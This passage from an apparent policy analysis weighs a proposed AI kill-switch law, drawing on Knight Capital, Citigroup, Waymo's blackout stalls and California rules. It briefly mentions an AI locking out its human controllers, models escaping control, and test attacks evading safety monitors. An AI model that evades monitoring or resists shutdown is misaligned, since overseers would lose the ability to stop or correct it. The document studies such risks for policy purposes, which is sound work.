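An automated trading system is closer to an online agent, because it acts faster than people can follow and its effects spread to other companies' systems. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a fault in its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

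The router ran on eight servers. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of them but missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old function. When the market opened, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated the function again. Knight had moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, so the function kept sending orders. The router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

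Knight lost an average of roughly $10.2 million a minute. If the losses had been even, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million and saved $409 million. The saving would probably have been larger, because Knight's staff made the fault worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running the old function too.

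From about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw unusually large positions building up in one account. But Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they let an evaluation continue after an alert.

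An automatic limit would have stopped the router much faster than any person could. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold. If the positions built up at an even pace, they grew by almost $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have halted the router within the first second. Such a low limit might also have interrupted normal trading, because the account held positions from several sources. Still, Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups and could have built one for the router.

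### The rule that already applied to Knight

Knight's lack of controls violated the SEC's market access rule, which was already in force. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with parts of it from July 2011 and the rest by the end of November 2011. The rule requires automatic controls that block orders if they exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes or duplicates. Brokers must also describe their controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

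The rule does not explicitly require a kill switch. But the SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Knight had assessed its controls and concluded that it complied with the rule. Its staff listed the controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed the system involved without checking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate which, because of a drafting error, stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

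An AI developer could make the same mistake with an inventory of its stop controls. Every switch on the list might pass its test even though the list omits the system that most needs a switch.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The penalty was 2.6% of the firm's loss from the fault, so the loss was probably a stronger warning to other brokers. AI developers have a weaker financial incentive to shut down a harmful model. Knight lost its own money every minute the router kept running, but a developer may keep earning revenue from the model while other people bear the damage.

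Knight's case shows that a firm can have a legal duty, a written review and a signed certificate but no working stop. One accident cannot show whether the market access rule works overall, though. Successful controls are much less visible than failed ones, because a blocked order leaves no loss to count.

### The EU's kill functionality

The EU explicitly requires a kill switch for algorithmic trading. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to be able to "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all" of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. This covers orders from individual traders and trading desks as well as from the firm as a whole. According to ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, firms can meet this requirement without a single button that cancels everything.

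An inspector can test this duty more easily than a general duty to "shut down" an AI system. The firm could place small test orders at three exchanges and cancel them, and the exchanges' records would show whether any were still open.

Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades or stop an algorithm from sending new orders. Knight's faulty orders quickly became millions of trades, so cancelling the few still open would have achieved little unless Knight had also stopped the router. The EU regulation therefore also requires real-time monitoring and automatic limits on orders. It includes a market equivalent of a safe state, in that firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions.

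Trading firms must test an algorithm before they deploy it or substantially update it, and must keep the test environment separate from live trading. Every year they must also assess their own compliance and stress-test their systems. One of these tests must run twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. AI developers could stress-test their stop controls in the same way.

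British regulators kept these rules after the country left the EU. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it and sent the remaining $189 billion to an algorithm that was to sell the shares over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order. The regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Citigroup about £62 million over the incident in 2024.

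This is better evidence that stop controls help than the absence of another failure like Knight's. The automatic block caught more than half of the mistaken order, and the trader cancelled the rest before the algorithm had sold even 1% of it. But a stricter automatic limit could have rejected the whole order, and the trader had time to cancel only because the algorithm was selling gradually.

If a trading firm can't stop its own algorithm, the exchange can refuse its orders. A companion regulation, reproduced in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires trading venues to have policies on their members' kill functionality and on suspending a member's access. An AI agent, by contrast, may work through hundreds of unrelated websites and services, none of which could block all its actions.

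### Stalled taxis in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send requests for a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. However, there were so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars stayed stopped until they received an answer.

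Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Suppose each could answer one request a minute, and the cars sent 100 a minute. The backlog would grow by 30 a minute and reach 1,800 after an hour. Such a system can work well for months and then fail quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

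People had to retrieve the cars by hand in at least 63 cases. SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, which can cost a life, and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) notes that Waymo described these obstructions to the state regulator as a "small number of instances".

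The city also struggled to reach the company. Its emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Engineers generally program such cars to stop and request help when the situation is unclear. That is usually safe for one car on a quiet street, but when hundreds of cars did it during a blackout, they became a hazard.

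Waymo then used a different kind of stop, in which it suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. This controlled stop cleared the roads, but Waymo delayed it to let passengers finish their trips. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars can cross dark junctions without contacting remote staff. This removes the bottleneck by removing a human check, which is reasonable only if the cars handle such junctions well by themselves.

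### California's rules for driverless fleets

California has since tightened its rules for stopping and moving driverless cars. It passed the underlying statute in 2024, before the power cut, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the regulations in April 2026. Since 1 July, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The remote employee who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or have it move as the official directs.

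Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, for example around a fire. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that cars already in the area must leave. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, gives the company two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet, but that limit doesn't cover how long the cars take to leave. A company that received a message at 20:00 and instructed its fleet at 20:02 would meet the limit even if a car stayed stuck in the area until 20:40.

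The California DMV's draft had gone further. According to the *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV changed the definition of an area to avoid after commenters objected that the draft imposed duties beyond the statute. An AI law that sets a time limit would need to specify just as carefully whether the period ends when the company sends a stop command or when the last copy stops.

The regulations also require a company applying for a permit to describe how a car would come to a controlled stop after a failure, including, as far as practicable, moving a safe distance from the traffic lanes. A car that loses all power cannot do that, so designers have to keep some functions working during a failure.

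Three days after the statute took effect, robotaxis again blocked roads in San Francisco, during the Fourth of July fireworks. The city had arranged a virtual boundary in advance to manage traffic, but cars stalled in the crowds and some reportedly ran out of battery power. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some removals took three to four hours because tow trucks could not get through. The incident shows that a car that cannot move cannot follow an instruction to leave an area, but it doesn't prove that the new duties failed, since the planned boundary may not have been an emergency instruction under the statute.

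#### Switching off freeway driving

The California DMV can also restrict one function and leave the rest of a service running. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets it limit a company's fleet size, hours, area or types of road, immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard. The company can have the restriction lifted by submitting data that convince the DMV it has fixed the problem.

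On 11 November 2026, the DMV used such a restriction to ban Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Three taxis had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's service on ordinary streets continues and that the company also suspended freeway trips in other states.

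Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of similar incidents, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. The new incidents came after both, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The pause limited the danger while Waymo worked on a repair, but the repair was inadequate. The DMV now wants evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no such condition for lifting an emergency order.

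The freeway ban is the clearest of these precedents for an individually disableable component. Waymo can enforce it without judging what a car or passenger intends, because freeways are mapped and the company controls its cars' routes. Removing a web browser from an AI agent is similar, but a model's ability to find software flaws has no such clear boundary. Even the freeway ban restricts only where the cars can go, so a car that misreads a construction zone on a freeway might also misread one on a city street, though probably at a lower speed.

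### The conditions that made stopping effective

Stop controls in these industries worked best when people knew which state was safe, one operator was responsible, the fault was detected quickly, and the operator had tested the stop under realistic conditions. AI systems differ in how well they meet these criteria.

| Condition | Hosted model used only for chat | Agents working on customers' systems |
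|---|---|---|
| Known safe state | Usually simple: the model stops answering | Depends on the task, such as a half-finished payment or database conversion |
| One responsible operator | The developer | Often divided among the developer, the customer and cloud companies |
| Quick detection | Varies: a service failure is obvious, but harmful advice may go unnoticed | Difficult when harmful actions resemble ordinary work |
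| Regular tests | Practical on test accounts and retiring models | Harder, because a test may interrupt real work on other companies' systems |

Companies can improve some of these conditions before they deploy an agent. They could define a safe stopping point for each task and name one person who may stop the agent. They could also copy the trading industry's automatic limits. An agent that normally changes 20 customer records an hour could lose its write access after changing 100, even if no one yet understands why it changed so many. Such a limit would not catch a single disastrous action, and it would miss changes made by a separate script unless the database enforced the limit too.

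Tests also have to match the scale of the system. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked during smaller power cuts, but those gave little indication of what would happen when hundreds of cars needed help on the same day. A developer that runs tens of thousands of agents should test its stop controls with that many, and include the employees who would answer the alerts.

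## The case for and against a legal mandate

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that someone should be able to stop an AI system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the AI Kill Switch Act but accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems. He and the bill's supporters disagree about whether a law would make companies better at doing so, and whether the benefit would justify the side effects.

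### Whether companies would prepare without a law

Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, makes the basic argument for a mandate in a statement from Ted Lieu's office. He points out that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions or escapes human control. Another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants a reliable off switch to be a condition of deploying any advanced model, according to MacKenzie in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*.

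The usual reply is that developers can already stop a hosted model. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said that AI systems can't yet take over computers and make themselves impossible to shut down, and that the kill-switch debate shows how "nontechnical" some participants are. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Gates would rather make monitoring mandatory. Companies are also building stop controls without a legal mandate. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for fully automatic shutdowns in severe cases. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account.

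The Hugging Face break-in partly supports Gates, because most of the delay was in detection, and a duty to own a switch would not have sped that up. Monitors also need improvement. In an Anthropic test that Scribner cites, half of 40 specially designed attacks evaded monitoring in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. But a monitor helps only if somebody acts on its alerts, and OpenAI's staff let the evaluations continue after an alert in June and later overlooked a running copy of the model. A law that only required a switch would therefore add little, while one that required a complete inventory, regular drills and a rule to pause when in doubt would address mistakes that a leading developer has made.

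#### The motive to keep a model running

A company with a working switch may not want to use it. If a model earns $20 million a day, withdrawing it for 18 days, the length of time the controls on Claude Fable 5 lasted, would cost the company $360 million, while much of the harm from leaving it on may fall on other people. The Associated Press reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, told colleagues that technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves.

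OpenAI offers some evidence to the contrary. In September it held back its Astra 6.1 model because it had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). That decision was costly, but easier than withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses already use. Senator Kennedy's bill would do little about the motive to keep such a model running because it leaves the decision with the company. Lieu's bill would change that motive through emergency orders and fines.

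Competition also gives companies a reason not to act first, because one that pauses its agents after every unexplained alert works more slowly than a rival that ignores the alerts. A law could bind them all at once. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues instead that developers who can stop their agents will ship products faster and win customers, because "brakes are the reason cars go fast". If he is right, there is less need for a law. However, customers can't easily tell a good switch from a bad one. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that a mandate would let organisations rely on controls they can verify instead of vendors' claims. Organisations could verify the controls only if somebody published test results, which Lieu's bill doesn't require.

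#### Acting before an emergency

Steinhauser praises the bill's sponsors for acting before a crisis forces them to. Engineers can separate shutdown controls from the rest of a system more easily while building it than while hostile agents are running on it. Officials also make better rules when they have time to plan than when they improvise, as the Commerce Department did in June.

Opponents answer that Congress could get the details wrong. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI legislation can't be rushed, WLRN reports. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* describes concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. That charge is doubtful, since a draft of the bill predates OpenAI's disclosure. But the bill does need more work, because its treatment of testing and unreleased models is unclear. Congress could require inventories and drills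 now and take longer to decide which events should trigger a government order, because a badly chosen trigger could do much more damage than an unnecessary drill.

### Objections to the mandate itself

#### A floor that becomes a ceiling

Thierer warned in Reason that companies tend to meet a regulatory standard and stop there, which could create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Knight Capital, for example, had a signed certificate but no procedure for halting its router.

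The argument holds only if developers would compete, without a mandate, on how well they can stop their models. Perez found that three leading developers' safety frameworks include no commitment to such control, which suggests that developers would not compete on it. Even a modest legal minimum would require more than those frameworks do. Congress could also give companies a reason to exceed the minimum, for instance by requiring them to publish how long each annual drill took.

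#### Harmless software

Senator Rand Paul asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis", Anews reports. Lieu's dollar thresholds would exempt small programs, but it is unclear whether that includes small programs that run on a covered model.

Disableable components partly answer Paul's objection. If a developer can block requests for attack code without blocking medical questions, officials have less reason to shut down the whole model. The objection therefore also supports requiring controls on single functions, which Lieu's bill makes optional.

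#### A target for attackers

A group of lawyers and technologists argues in the Washington Examiner article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* that kill switches would "invite new risks and dangers" for critical infrastructure. They want regulation to focus on rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. An attacker would value a control that could take a model away from hundreds of banks and hospitals at once, and might trigger it by stealing an engineer's login or sending the company a forged government order. Reason notes that fear of creating a single point of failure helped defeat a proposal for an "internet kill switch" in 2010.

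However, a developer's engineers can already stop its models, so that target exists without a law. A mandate would make the target more dangerous if it required every company to install the same software or give the government a direct connection, but Lieu's bill requires neither. Someone who forged an order would still have to fool the company's staff, who could call the department back on a known number before stopping anything.

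The Washington Examiner article opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its human controllers. To guard against this, a well-written mandate would require keeping the shutdown controls on separate machines.

#### Published copies and foreign rivals

Developers cannot stop copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded, so a mandate could give false assurance to people who assume that a kill switch works on all AI. Legislators can avoid this by saying plainly which systems the law covers. The mandate is less valuable because it can't reach those copies, but it still has value because the strongest closed models remain several months ahead of the best open ones.

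Thierer also worries that a mandate could put American developers at a disadvantage, because American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. He compares AI with commercial drones, where the United States imposed years of approvals and China, with looser rules, came to dominate the market. The comparison fits a licensing system better than a kill-switch mandate, because a company can keep an inventory and run drills without having to wait for permission to release a model.

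Actual shutdowns are a bigger competitive risk, as the foreign reaction to the June order showed. The power to order a shutdown could drive customers away even if preparing for one cost developers almost nothing.

Other governments have a similar worry. The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The quotation in the title continues "created in the US". A country that hosts few frontier models would gain little from a switch that covers only domestic ones.

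#### Large companies

Big developers can afford compliance more easily. If it costs each company $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Lieu's bill exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, which protects most start-ups, but the smallest covered company would still spend the largest share of its revenue on compliance.

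Smaller laboratories have reason to watch how officials write the details of a mandate. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that they were unhappy after the White House discussed frontier rules in August with companies such as OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has accused AI companies of "moat digging", or using regulation to keep out challengers. He was talking about their interest in antitrust exemptions for safety work, so his remark is only indirect evidence about kill switches.

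### What stops when a widely used model stops

The cost of a shutdown depends on how many people use the model, what they use it for and whether they have a substitute.

| User | What the model might do | First hours without it | After several days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Draft notes, check prescriptions | Doctors write notes and pharmacists check doses by hand | Longer waits; tired staff miss more errors |
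| Bank | Screen payments for fraud | Staff hold suspicious payments or let them through | A backlog of payments, or more fraud |
| Software company | Write code, answer its customers' questions | Programmers slow down; products built on the model fail | Missed deadlines and refunds |
| Cyber defender | Find and repair flaws | The search slows or stops | Attackers with other models may find the flaws first |

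Suppose a hospital has 500 doctors, and a model saves each of them 40 minutes a day on notes. Without it, the hospital loses about 333 hours a day, as if 42 doctors had missed an eight-hour shift. Over 18 days, that comes to 6,000 hours. Doctors can recover some of the time by writing shorter notes, but the hospital can't undo the harm if a patient waits too long for treatment.

The June order is the most direct evidence of how a mandate could affect cyber defenders. Elly Rostoum, in an essay for the think tank CEPA, argues that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. Anthropic showed the disputed research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the controls on Fable 5 harmed US cybersecurity. But Anthropic chose Moussouris as the reviewer, and judging by the essay, neither she nor Rostoum counted the flaws that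 went unrepaired. Defenders could also still use Anthropic's older models, so they lost only the added capability of the new ones, which probably mattered a lot for difficult work and little for routine repairs.

Outages of ordinary software give a better idea of the money involved. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion, including about $1.9 billion in health care and $1.15 billion in banking.

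In November 2026, another series of failures affected email, air travel and banking. Giella reports disruptions at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, but gives no figure for the losses. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said an investigation had found neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated operation by another state.

Neither case was an AI shutdown. When a model stops, the computers around it keep working, so people can often return to older methods. But a government order could last much longer than a typical software failure, and staff may have forgotten the older methods. Losses from a shutdown will grow as companies give agents more work that employees no longer do.

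### What a fallback would cost

Guccione told ITPro that small companies are more likely to depend on a single frontier model because they can't afford several. He recommends that organisations list which business processes rely on which models and then arrange a fallback for the most important ones. Gary Barlet of Illumio advises organisations to avoid needless dependence on one supplier.

A second supplier costs money even when nobody uses it. Suppose a payments company loses $1 million for each day without its main model, and a tested backup costs $500,000 a year and reduces the daily loss to $300,000. The backup saves $700,000 per day of outage, so it pays for itself if the main model is unavailable for more than about 17 hours a year, whatever the cause.

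A small accountancy firm would get a very different result. If it loses $2,000 a day without the model, and a $20,000 backup reduces that to $600, the backup would pay for itself only if the model were down for more than 14 days a year. Requiring every business customer to buy a backup would therefore waste money. It makes more sense to require hospitals, payment systems and utilities to have one, because interruptions there also hurt people who never chose the supplier.

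Backups can also fail together. If a model with 40% of the market stops and its users spread evenly across the others, the remaining suppliers face 67% more work. They probably won't keep that many chips idle, so customers would wait in line, as Waymo's stalled taxis did. Suppliers could spare hospitals and other critical users the wait by agreeing in advance to serve them first, which would cost far less than the spare chips.

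Developers could also keep an older model available as a backup. Lieu's bill includes this only as a measure to consider and does not specify who would pay.

### When a mandate would pay for itself

A simple comparison shows which of these disputes matter most. A mandate is worth having if

p × r × H > C + f × D

where p is the yearly chance of an emergency, r the share of the harm that the mandate prevents, and H the harm without it. C is the yearly cost of compliance, f the expected number of wrongful shutdowns a year that the mandate adds, and D the cost of each.

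In a hypothetical example, an emergency that would cause $100 billion in harm has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a mandate would prevent 20% of that harm. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.20 × $100 billion, or $200 million a year. If compliance costs $50 million a year and the mandate adds a 2% yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown costing $5 billion, the expected cost is $50 million + 0.02 × $5 billion, or $150 million a year. The expected net benefit is $50 million a year.

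| Assumptions | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $200 million | $150 million | $50 million gain |
| The mandate prevents 10% of the harm | $100 million | $150 million | $50 million loss |
| Narrower triggers halve the chance of a wrongful shutdown | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million gain |
| Only the company decides: 10% of harm prevented, no wrongful government orders | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million gain |

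Halving r turns the gain into a loss of the same size, so the result depends heavily on how effective the mandate is. One way to reach 20% is to assume that 60% of the harm comes from models the law covers, that in two-thirds of those cases the company would have acted too slowly without the law, and that acting in time prevents half the harm. If developers can already stop their models, as some claim, the two-thirds figure should be much lower. The spread of open-weight models reduces the share of harm that comes from covered models, and slow detection reduces the share that the mandate can prevent.

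The last row resembles Kennedy's approach. It does as well as the starting case despite preventing half as much harm, because officials can't order a mistaken shutdown. A government power to issue orders is justified only if it prevents enough additional harm to outweigh the additional mistakes. Only additional mistakes count because the Commerce Department could already take models offline under export law. If Congress replaced that power with a narrower one, f could be negative.

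Fallbacks reduce D, and halving it would save $50 million a year, enough to pay for the $500,000 backup at 100 companies. A duty covering more companies would need other benefits to justify it, such as protection against ordinary outages.

A much larger possible harm doesn't by itself justify a mandate. ControlAI, one of the bill's backers, worries about human extinction, but a system capable of that might also be able to evade a switch. If a disaster would cause $10 trillion of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a mandate that prevents 1% of the harm has a benefit of only $100 million a year. Nobody has reliable figures for such cases, so these calculations are most useful for comparing versions of a law.

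### Liability, licensing, audits and the September accord

Lawmakers could try to make AI systems safer without requiring a switch, or combine a switch with other measures.

| Approach | When it works | What it could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | After harm, though the threat works earlier | A financial reason to stop a dangerous model | The company may be unable to pay |
| Licensing | Before release | Proof of a working stop before customers depend on the model | Delays, and dangers that appear only in use |
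| Audits | Before or between emergencies | Independent tests of the switch | An auditor can't stop the model |
| Voluntary accord | Whenever companies choose | Quick adoption without a new law | No penalty for breaking it |

Liability would make developers pay for the damage their systems cause and let them decide how to prevent it. That works well for moderate losses. But a company with $20 billion in assets can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so it has reason to worry about only a fifth of the damage. Victims would also have to prove which model harmed them, which could take years.

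A licensing system could refuse a model whose developer fails a shutdown drill. This would catch a missing switch early, but it would also cause the delays that worry Thierer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce could instead license the independent organisations that assess developers. WLRN reports that the required audits and assessments would depend on a company's revenue and resources.

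The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports mandatory audits. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. Audits complement a kill-switch mandate because companies may do little more than paperwork if nobody checks that their switches work. They can't replace the mandate, because without it a company found to have no working switch would have no legal duty to install one.

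The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September relies on audits too. According to NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026), each company should have:

- controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes problems.

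None of these measures explicitly requires a way to stop a model. The accord also has no penalties, and it doesn't settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. Elon Musk called it "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than companies assessing only themselves. The accord says it may make sense to turn the measures into law later. If Congress does, it could add a shutdown drill to the external audit with a single clause.

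### What the polls measured

Lieu's office says that 86% of voters in a poll supported "this exact kind" of shutdown capability, but the poll question was much less specific. For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters in an online panel said whether they agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The question didn't mention a mechanism, the cost or who would be in charge. Agreement was 88% among Democrats, 83% among Republicans and 74% among voters under 35. The margin of error for the full sample was 4.2 points.

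People readily agree with a safeguard that seems to have no drawbacks. When the institute asked people to choose between two approaches, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. This result is probably a better guide to support for a mandate, although the question was about review, not shutdown. The survey ended on 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, so respondents had not yet seen a government shutdown of a frontier model.

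Other polls found broad concern about AI but did not cover kill switches. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 80% of registered voters wanted regulation to put protecting the public first, and 19% chose promoting innovation. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority favour making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Klaassen and Frazier cite a Politico poll in which six in ten adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause.

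### Where the White House and the companies stand

Trump has spoken more favorably about kill switches than about regulation. Asked in April whether the government should have safeguards such as a kill switch, he answered, "There should be" (Reuters, *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks*, 2026). By September he was calling the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". On the day of the accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology and rejected calls for guardrails (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance has also been cautious about new limits, and Johnson has largely deferred to the White House (The Korea Times, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026).

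The companies are divided. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk called in September for slower development and more oversight, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed each company's own responsibility. Supporting oversight doesn't necessarily mean supporting a kill-switch law. OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment on Lieu's bill in July, according to Arab48's *مشروع قانون أميركي يقترح "زر قتل" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026).

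OpenAI has been more specific about other proposals. In June it published its own blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) discusses in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, backed the Obernolte–Trahan framework and a Senate proposal from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, he summed up the company's position as "Whatever we can get through". The Associated Press noted on 4 December that it was still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept in practice.

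Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump threatened before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so supporters of a mandate will need either his signature or many Republican votes.
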